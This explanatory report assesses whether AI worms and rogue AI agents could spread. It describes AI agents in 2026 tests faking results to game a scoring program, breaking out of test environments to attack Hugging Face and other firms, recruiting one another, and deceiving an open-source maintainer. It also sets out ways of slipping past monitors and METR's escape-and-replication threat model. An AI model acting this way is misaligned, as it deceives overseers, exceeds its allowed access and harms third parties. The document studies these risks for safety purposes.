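Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match the ability of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small models able to carry their own weights from device to device "may be possible soon after". TechRadar merged the two predictions, reporting that self-replicating AI worms could become feasible by the end of the year.

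The forecast extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at the long sequence of steps that replication requires. A small model trained specifically for those steps could also be better at them than its score suggests. GLM-5.2 succeeded only in a simplified test with some of the security removed, so a small model that matched it would not necessarily be able to spread among real devices.

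A higher score would not by itself solve the problem of speed. A better model might need fewer tokens because it made fewer mistakes, but a TV box would still produce them slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect household devices to gain computing power while capable models get smaller. Some new security cameras and video-conferencing systems already contain chips designed to run AI models. Zhou and Freeman also describe their estimates of speed and spread as rough, because these rest on one type of device and one past botnet, ETV Bharat reports. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

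At the end of October 2026, the forecast still had two months to run, so it was too early to say whether it had come true. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have put the time to be really worried around the summer of 2027, though he thought Anthropic might have better information. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News that the probability of AI models spreading on their own was unknown, but was neither zero nor 100 percent.

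The forecast would be confirmed if a model with 30 billion weights or fewer completed the eight-device test without a larger model directing it. To show that an AI worm could live on household hardware, the model would also have to run on the devices it had infected and make new copies faster than owners unplugged those devices.

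## Could someone release it as a weapon, as a terrorist might release a pathogen?

To be useful as a weapon, an AI worm would only have to last long enough to do its damage, not survive for years on household devices. No public report of anyone using a self-spreading AI weapon had appeared by mid-November 2026, but states have already used ordinary worms to attack their enemies, and attackers have begun to leave whole stages of a break-in to AI agents.

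### What counts as cyberterrorism

Denning (2000), in *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, told the US Congress that cyberterrorism means unlawful attacks, or threats of attack, against computers, networks and the information on them, made to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. The attack must also cause violence against people or property, or at least enough harm to generate fear. Her examples include deaths, explosions, contaminated water and severe economic loss. An attack that is mainly a costly nuisance does not qualify. The chapter *Cyberterrorism* calls this perhaps the most widely known definition.

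Under Denning's test, a gang that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom is committing a crime rather than terrorism, even if patients die, because it wants money. Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption, whatever the motive, so it can be part of a crime, a terrorist campaign or a war. An attack by one state on another during an armed conflict would normally count as an act of war. The boundaries between these categories are unclear because Denning's test covers an attack's purpose and effect but doesn't specify who carries it out.

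The attacks on refrigeration in autumn 2026 fall near those borders. On the night of 11 October, hackers raised the temperature of fridges and freezers in shops across France. They targeted 700 commercial sites, and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that the head of one supermarket chain put the losses at tens of millions of euros. A second wave in early November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and refrigerators holding French blood supplies. Staff noticed the rising temperatures and saved the blood.

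On 9 November France accused Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French officials said they had linked the unit to the computers used in the sabotage, recognised its pattern of intrusion and found traces of Farsi. Iran rejected the accusation as baseless (KJZZ, *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France*, 2026). The accusation covers only the attacks in France, although at least 11 other European countries reported similar ones (Arab News, *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran's shadow war*). The published evidence is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, and Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion.

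If France is right, the attackers had a political aim, damaged property and caused some alarm, so the campaign arguably passes Denning's test. French ministers called it sabotage, and it took place during a war between Iran and the United States that had begun in February. The attackers did not need a worm or an AI model. Experts blamed old, internet-exposed controllers with weak or default passwords and saw no evidence that AI was involved, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

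### How far the comparison with a pathogen goes

Self-spreading software is fairly similar to a pathogen in how it spreads and how easily whoever releases it can lose control of it, but much less similar in how it would kill people and how people would recover from it.

Software is far easier to *acquire* than a pathogen. Someone who wants a dangerous pathogen needs a living sample or a laboratory that can make one, and governments restrict both. Anyone can copy a program at no cost and send it across a border in seconds. The source code of Mirai and Shai-Hulud is public, as are the weights of many capable models, although most of the Toronto worm's tools have not been made public.

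Possessing a pathogen or malicious software isn't enough, because building and using a weapon also takes skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. A programmer has an advantage over a bioterrorist because he can test a worm many times on a private network and fix whatever fails, whereas nobody can repeatedly test a pathogen on people in secret. His tests are still limited, because a private network can't reproduce the whole internet.

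The same basic equations describe how worms and pathogens spread, but a worm can spread much faster. A person with smallpox usually takes more than a week to fall ill and infect others, while a machine infected by the Slammer worm began sending out copies at once. Millions of computers may also run the same faulty program, so an attack that works on one works on all of them. But for the same reason, a single patch can protect them all once the manufacturer has one.

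The best evidence about *control* comes from the NotPetya worm. In June 2017 hackers placed it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that many businesses used to file their taxes. It demanded a ransom, but there was no working way to restore its victims' files, so its purpose was destruction. The United States, Britain and several other governments blamed the Russian military. The worm spread through international companies' networks from their Ukrainian offices, and shut down much of the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also hit Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft.

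The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar cite more than $14 billion for NotPetya and WannaCry together. These totals are rough because much of the loss was business that companies could not do while their computers were down. It is unclear whether Russia intended the damage abroad, but it probably did not intend to attack its own oil company.

A pathogen would be at least as hard to confine to one country as a worm. A worm's programmer can, however, limit it in ways that a pathogen's maker cannot, by adding a list of permitted targets or, as in Code Red, a date on which the program stops. These limits can fail if the programmer makes a mistake, and an AI worm that could edit its own code might remove them.

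*Attribution* can be slow for both software and pathogens. France took four weeks to accuse Iran publicly of the October attacks, and Microsoft had privately tied Iran to them at least two weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times. Nobody has identified the author of Slammer. The FBI took almost seven years to name its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, who killed himself before he could stand trial. Cyberattacks therefore do not seem uniquely anonymous, though an attacker can plant false clues more easily in software than in a sample of bacteria.

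The largest difference from a pathogen is that a worm infects computers, so it can harm people only through what those computers do. In 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Most deaths from a worm would probably be indirect like this one, for example because hospitals lost their records or a district lost its water. A few could be more direct, for instance if an attacker overheated industrial equipment.

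To kill thousands of people, a worm would probably have to disable an essential service over a large area for longer than backups and supplies last. Hospitals have generators, water companies can operate some equipment by hand, and shops hold several days' food. The death toll would depend heavily on how quickly the service was restored.

People can repair computers much more completely than they can reverse an epidemic. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days after NotPetya. In the refrigeration attacks, a technician regained control of an Athens butcher's unit in two hours. The Belgian chain Delhaize soon had all its stores fully operational again, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

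Recovery is slower when an attack damages equipment or hits everyone at once. Technicians had to inspect the French refrigeration systems site by site, and a burnt-out power-grid transformer can take more than a year to replace. Even so, an engineer with a clean backup can restore a computer to its earlier state, whereas a death from disease is irreversible.

### Who would release it?

States have the most skilled hackers and the clearest record of using worms as weapons. Dubber and Lazar argue that states also have a strong reason to build military AI cyber agents. Governments already threaten one another's power, fuel and water supplies, because disrupting civilian life can force concessions. Dubber and Lazar therefore expect states to aim military agents at infrastructure from the start, and they fear that an arms race would lead states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

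They describe an agent with separate, specialised parts for gathering information, finding weaknesses, writing code, deceiving people and directing the other parts. In their example, a government orders the agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent identifies the electoral commission, breaks in and reads its documents to learn when the commission prints the voter rolls. It then wipes the records shortly before the printing date, when the damage will be hardest to repair.

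In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar found that AI could already help with every stage of an attack, and thought the main remaining task was to join the stages. They were least confident about the last stage, in which the agent must decide for itself how to achieve the mission's purpose. Joining the stages may be harder than this suggests, because the chances of failure at each stage compound, as they do in self-replication.

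Dubber and Lazar respond to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile by pointing out that network traffic follows explicit rules, so a program can interpret it more easily than a robot can interpret a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage although neither could adapt. This is a good reply about spreading but a weaker one about what happens next, because an agent that has entered a power company's network must still understand the particular equipment there to cause a long blackout.

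NotPetya also gives states a reason to avoid this kind of weapon. If a government wants to frighten another without starting a larger war, it needs to choose its targets and judge the damage. An operation like the one against French refrigerators lets it do both without self-spreading code. A self-spreading weapon would make more sense to a government that faced defeat or cared little about damage elsewhere. Dubber and Lazar also warn against giving such agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to contain them.

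Criminals usually want money and have no reason to kill their victims. They might release an AI worm, but they would be less likely to use it to try to cause mass death. They could still contribute to a worse attack by selling the tools, and they might misjudge how far a worm would spread or which hospitals depended on the computers it disabled.

The people most like bioterrorists are those who want to kill indiscriminately. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. It also ran a software business. According to Denning, Tokyo's police discovered in March 2000 that Aum had developed the system they used to track 150 police vehicles, and that the cult had received classified data on 115 of them. Aum had also written software for at least 80 companies and ten government agencies, mostly through other contractors,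 so the customers had little chance of knowing who wrote it.

Aum could have hidden malicious code in those programs, though Denning does not report that it did. It chose chemical and biological weapons for mass murder. The case suggests that a group with apocalyptic aims can acquire technical skill and access to important computers without regarding software as the best way to kill.

ChaosGPT shows that a person who asks an AI to cause destruction might have little capability to cause it. In April 2023, someone set up ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, and told it to destroy humanity. Auto-GPT, released weeks earlier, let OpenAI's models break a goal into subtasks. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, wrote about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted threats on Twitter until the site suspended its account. It also asked another AI agent for help, but that agent refused. ChaosGPT harmed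 nobody, and its creator may have meant it as a joke.

The failure is weak evidence about later agents, because the models of 2023 lost track of much simpler tasks. The more lasting lesson is that somebody tried so quickly. When millions of people can use a tool, a few will give it the worst instruction they can think of, out of malice, curiosity or a wish for attention, and a capable agent might do the same damage whatever the motive.

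### The case for scepticism, and what AI changes

In 2000, Denning considered the threat of cyberterrorism mainly theoretical. Many hackers could attack computer systems but did not want to cause violence, and terrorists seemed to lack the skill or the interest to carry out such attacks. She cited a 1999 study from the Naval Postgraduate School, which estimated that a group starting from nothing would need six to ten years to reach the highest of three levels of capability. According to the study, only religious groups were likely to seek that level, because their violence was already indiscriminate.

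Terrorists also had reasons to prefer physical weapons. They tend to stick with methods they know, because success matters more to them than originality. The damage from a cyberattack is hard to predict because computer systems are complicated, and an attack that injures nobody has less emotional effect. "For now, the truck bomb poses a much greater threat than the logic bomb," Denning told Congress. A logic bomb is malicious code that waits for a set condition before it acts. Her judgement has held up well, as terrorists have continued to kill people mainly with bombs, guns, knives and vehicles.

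AI weakens the part of this argument about skill. In November 2026 the FBI warned that one open-source AI framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The security company Mandiant investigated an attacker who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of login credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A group that once needed years to train its own hackers might now manage an attack like this much sooner.

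Disabling a country's electricity is much harder than stealing passwords, though. AI agents have mostly helped attackers use familiar methods faster, and even the Toronto worm depended on skilled people to build the software around its model. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that AI was lowering the barriers for ordinary criminals, while state-backed groups still had an advantage in long, sophisticated operations.

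AI does less to change terrorists' other reasons for preferring a bomb. A blackout still lacks the immediate horror of an explosion, and a worm that makes its own decisions is even harder to predict than an ordinary one. AI might also make physical, chemical or biological attacks easier, so someone who wants to kill many people would not necessarily switch to software. Groups that want disruption more than death would gain most, as would individuals who could not have recruited a team. Denning herself expected the threat to grow as terrorists became more familiar with computers and more physical devices went online.

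### Many actors, each unlikely to act

A small chance that any one person or group releases a destructive worm can become a large chance that somebody does. Suppose that N actors are able to do it, and that each does so in a given year with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one release is therefore

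1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor able to release such software independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one release in a year is 9.5% with 100 such actors and 63% with 1,000.

| Chance that one actor releases a worm in a year | 10 able actors | 100 able actors | 1,000 able actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
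| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The values in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or N, but they show why cheaper tools could matter even if almost everyone behaves well. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times N, so having ten times as many able actors adds about as much risk as making each of them ten times as likely to act. But if AI mostly gives this ability to office workers and students who would never release a worm, the average p falls as N rises.

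The assumption of independence hides several things. A war might give many governments and their supporters a motive in the same month, and a newly published tool might give hundreds of groups the means. A patch could equally defeat all of them at once. To see what such shared causes do, suppose there are 1,000 actors and an even chance that some common obstacle stops every one of them for the year. If there is no obstacle, each acts with probability 0.002. The average for each actor is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one release is now

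0.5 × (1 − 0.998^1000) ≈ 43%,

compared with 63% before. The expected number of releases is one a year in both cases. Shared causes make quiet years more common, but in the other years the releases come in clusters, just when defenders are already busy.

One actor's decision can also influence the next actor's. A successful attack might inspire imitators and give them code to copy, as happened after Mirai's author published his code. It might also lead owners to patch their machines, so that a second attempt would fail. The formula also leaves out the size of an attack. A worm that clogs a few thousand computers counts the same as one that disables a power grid, although far fewer actors could build the second.

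### What attackers do now

In September 2026 Google had not yet observed attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security. On 16 November Google reported the first case it knew of in which attackers had automated both finding and exploiting a vulnerability, without a human in the loop. The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Their system compared popular web applications before and after a security patch, identified the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on it and launched the attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had left comments in Russian.

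This was "discovery" only in a limited sense, because a patch shows roughly where a flaw is. The system had much less to find than someone looking for an unknown flaw, and it could succeed only against owners who had not yet installed the patch. A person had also built the system and apparently decided what it was for. The finding still matters for defence, because owners have traditionally had some time between a patch and the first attacks that use it. If machines write those attacks within hours, a company that patches once a month will often be too late.

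Google announced the report in a short post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promoted its AI security products. Its analysts were more restrained in the report itself. They expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in another three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, and said that attackers' current tools are fast but leave plenty of traces.

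CLOSEDQUORUM is Windows malware that researchers at the security group Cisco Talos described in September 2026. Malware of this kind usually waits for instructions from its operator's server, but CLOSEDQUORUM asks four commercial AI models to vote on what to do next and carries out the winning choice (Fetterman, *The Closed Quorum*, 2026). The models choose from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and making the infection harder to remove, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). The reported actions do not include spreading to another machine.

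It is also unclear whether anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM. The copy that Talos found contained dummy account details, so that copy could not have contacted the models. SC Media's *First 'autonomous AI C2 implant' uses panel of models to vote* reports that the researchers think the developer meant to supply it to other criminals, who would add their own details. The malware is weak in one respect because it depends on commercial services, and the companies can cut it off. Fetterman had expected a boom in such malware after the first case in July 2025. About a year later he could find only roughly nine named families, a few of them research demonstrations, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A new search method then turned up about 20 more examples.

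Google says the cost of good AI models is one of the main barriers for attackers, but criminals now sell stolen access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, an attempted break-in like the one assumed for the TV boxes, with 150,000 tokens of output, would cost between 1.5 cents and $3.75. The text the model has to read would raise the cost, perhaps many times over, but the total would still be small for a criminal group.

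The closest reported combination of AI and a worm in a real operation involved a group of spies linked to China. Help Net Security reported in September that they experimented with AI tools that wrote attack code and corrected errors, and used Shai-Hulud to collect credentials after breaking in. Shai-Hulud can spread by itself, but the report does not describe an AI model directing its spread. An attacker would have to combine AI direction with a self-spreading worm to turn the Toronto experiment into a weapon.

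## Could an AI system escape and spread without anyone intending it?

In July 2026 three organisations discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real companies or people without being told to. The testers had made mistakes, but the agents had also taken steps that no tester had planned. The cases therefore combine accidental escape, caused by the makers' errors, with the kind of independent action that rogue replication would require. As far as is known, none of them left an agent running on its own on the internet.

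### From escape to harm

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes how an AI system might escape and spread. First, a model gets out of its developer's control. An agent might copy its own weights to an outside machine, someone could steal them, or the developer could publish them. In the last two cases, a person only has to start an agent and stop supervising it.

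The agent then needs money and computing power. METR's example was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI counted about $2.9 billion in reported losses in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million, so METR's estimate holds only if the worldwide total is larger. Rogue agents have no legal identity, but METR thought they could get GPUs through shell companies. They could also buy gaming GPUs, which METR estimated at about a tenth of the computing power then used for inference.

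An agent that earns more than it costs to run can pay for copies of itself. At two dollars an hour, a rented GPU costs $48 a day. If each agent needed one GPU and earned $60 a day, four agents could pay for a fifth. METR saw no decisive barrier to a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers. An income of $145 million from email fraud would keep about 8,300 GPUs running all year at the same price. Since one GPU can serve several agents at once, that income might support tens of thousands of agents, but millions would need other income or much cheaper computing.

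To resist shutdown, the agents would spread across many small, hidden groups of computers. METR consulted experts and concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these groups if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. In the last stage, the agents would do large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks.

AI agents have done badly at some of the tasks involved, such as making money. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). If the agent kept to legal business, though, the result is weak evidence about whether agents could make money through fraud.

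There is a reasonable case for METR's decision to give this threat lower priority than others it was studying. Criminals with the same model can commit the same frauds and supply the judgement that agents lack, so a rogue population might add little to the harm that people would do anyway. A model able to prosper on its own might also be more dangerous inside the company that made it, where it would have far more computing power than it could buy. The case is weaker on persistence, because police can stop a gang's frauds by arresting its members but could not stop a rogue population that way.

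### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can use a given flaw to break into software. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

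Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw they named could not be used to break in. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI gave the three investigators, who came from METR and the research group Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

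Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer reached in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and broke into Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scoring worked.

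OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack peaked on 11 July. A large share of the runs ended early the next day, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

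OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents itself, so they had not multiplied. It does not list copied model weights among the results of the break-in. But on 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six containers that agents had created.

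OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity disabled the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

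The errors are hard to separate from the agents' own steps. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet. The model may have learned in training that it was useful to look for other agents and a way out. If so, the weak barriers in May partly caused what looked like initiative in July.

### When the barrier was missing or left open

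After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six affected runs in three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In each incident, a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a "configuration error" had connected an outside company's test environment to the internet when it should have been closed.

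The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, PBS reports. They got in by basic means such as weak passwords. Their instructions set a fictional scenario in which they had to find a secret hidden on another machine, so an agent might have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise. Of the summer's cases, this is the closest to an accidental escape, because the agents did what the testers had asked but on the wrong computers. Anthropic says the tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems, so the agents could not have taken their weights with them.

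Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of such tests is likely to see some failures. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July, even though the agents had not needed any sophisticated way of hiding.

AISI, the British government institute behind RepliBench, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates apply to one unusually permissive test, and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent.

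That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

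The agents did not try to break out of AISI's test environment, but one of them left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. The behaviour began three days before AISI's alarm on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but then needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left behind.

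AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own errors. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented all the violations. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

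### How much of the sequence happened

The incidents covered METR's stages very unevenly.

| Stage in METR's threat model | Closest event in summer 2026 | What did not happen, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets out | OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around their test and reached the internet | No agent took its weights with it |
| It acquires money and computing power | Agents used exposed credentials and ran code on other people's machines | No agent earned money or paid for its own inference |
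| It grows in number | Agents on the message board recruited hundreds of others | Every agent came from a run that the testers had started |
| It resists shutdown | Agents faked parts of their records and created accounts | No agent kept running after the testers stopped the model |
| It does harm | Agents broke into several organisations and tried to sabotage an open-source project | The damage stayed far below the scale that METR considered |

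The agents got furthest in the first stage, which requires hacking, and hardly began the third. As long as the weights stay with the developer, an agent can attack machines worldwide and still stop when the developer shuts down the model. OpenAI ended all training and inference with its research model on 25 July, but found and shut down another version from the same family four days later. An open-weight model would not depend on its developer in this way, since such models have copied themselves in replication tests.

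These accidents are not isolated. METR has listed 44 cases in which an agent from a large AI company defied its users, escaped from a test or invented its results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most such incidents may not involve any attempt to spread.

### Could agents run secretly inside an AI company?

An AI agent could get computing power without leaving its developer's systems. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if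 the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Companies train agents to finish tasks and often limit the computing power they can use, so taking more would sometimes help an agent succeed at ordinary work. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model, but the account for it had no credit left. Claude found someone offering a free model online and used that instead. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

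David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a Claude model trying to evade control, to see what opportunities it would have. Agents there often had the same permissions as the employees who used them, and some of the computing jobs they could start were not covered by the monitoring system. That left room to run roughly one copy of a leading model unmonitored. Taking model weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI would have been harder, because both companies required two people to approve access to them.

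The agents' means were much more limited. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Some agents disguised suspicious text in a simple code that the monitoring model could also read. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost at once if they could have read his notes, as they can often read a model's reasoning.

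Rein estimated that a rogue Claude trying to do anything significant would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. This was his own judgement about one company, not a figure that METR gave for all four. The incidents that came to light in July suggest that how soon a rogue AI is caught depends heavily on whether people act on what they see. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, but the company did not begin containing the agents behind the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, eight weeks later. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but nobody had permitted what they were doing.

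METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months, a more urgent warning than its 2024 ranking implied. However, the warning concerns agents using a company's own computers, so it isn't a revised estimate of how well a population of agents would survive on the open internet.

### Finishing a task or staying in existence

The transcripts suggest that the agents in July had a narrower aim than survival, although they did many things that an agent with a drive to survive might do, such as finding allies and altering records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, whenever agents discussed tampering with their records, their aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, mostly small tests of the method. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that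 the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

Several agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their runs or make their tasks impossible to complete, so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to take part. This is strong evidence against the idea that each agent's main aim was to keep itself running. It is weaker evidence about how the group would have responded to a threat to shut all of it down. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

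METR's wider review reached a similar conclusion. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits, but it reported no known case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The review came before the Hugging Face attack, however. Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's investigators, called it a major warning shot in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get.

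An agent without any lasting drive to survive can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, and the reason grows with the length of the task. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any hour that something interrupts an agent. The chance of an interruption is 1% in a one-hour task, but in a task of 200 hours it is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Making a spare copy would help the second agent a great deal but the first hardly at all. Once the task was over, neither would have a reason to continue. But a task such as keeping a website online or earning as much money as possible has no natural end, so an agent that merely pursues it could behave much like one that wants to survive.

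An activity can also continue after the agents that began it have stopped. On OpenAI's message board, new agents picked up work that others had begun, and one of the main coordinators took over from the agent that had started the board. AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. The activity could continue because the testers kept starting new agents, and these could find the records earlier ones had left. Deleting what an agent leaves behind is therefore as important as stopping the agent.

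### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a persistent botnet run by AI. Evidence from inside AI companies gives some reason to doubt this. It suggests that agents can barely tell a good plan for avoiding detection from a bad one, so they would probably make mistakes that exposed them during the months they would have to stay hidden. The agents that broke out in July also depended on models that their developers could switch off. Anthropic's commercial interest in such warnings is another reason for doubt.

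These objections are weaker once an agent has left its developer's systems. METR's reassuring finding applies to a company that keeps detailed records, controls all the machines and is determined to remove the agent. The owner of a hijacked TV box keeps no such records and may never learn that anything is wrong. Even Anthropic, which had the transcripts, took three months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations. A clumsy agent that would not survive an investigation could still last a long time on machines that nobody investigates.

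It is less clear how such a botnet would begin. The most capable models are the best at breaking into computers, but their weights are well guarded and too large for household devices. The models that could spread this way are weaker, and agents have shown little tendency to spread unprompted. A careless owner could still cause one to spread, for instance by telling an open-weight agent to earn money, letting it rent its own machines and then forgetting about it.

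## Can programs evolve without a designer?

Programs can evolve without anyone designing the results. Researchers have observed this since about 1990, but only in closed systems built for the purpose. No ordinary worm or virus is known to have evolved this way on real computers, although Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't rule it out.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Tom Ray describes an 80-instruction program he wrote that could only copy itself. He put one copy into a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. When its descendants had filled most of the space, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. The system also flipped about one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in 12 to 31 copies of the original program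 contained an error.

One such error produced a parasite. The original program measured its own length by searching for marker patterns at its start and end. A single flipped bit could make the marker in front of its copying routine match the end marker. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so the short program reproduced by using a neighbour's copying routine.

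Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some programs then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways to overcome it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next, and they took control of parasites and made them copy the hyper-parasites instead. Ray had programmed none of these relationships.

The programs also became more efficient. The smallest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Ray had set no goal for them, so selection favoured programs that left more copies, either by copying faster or by exploiting their neighbours.

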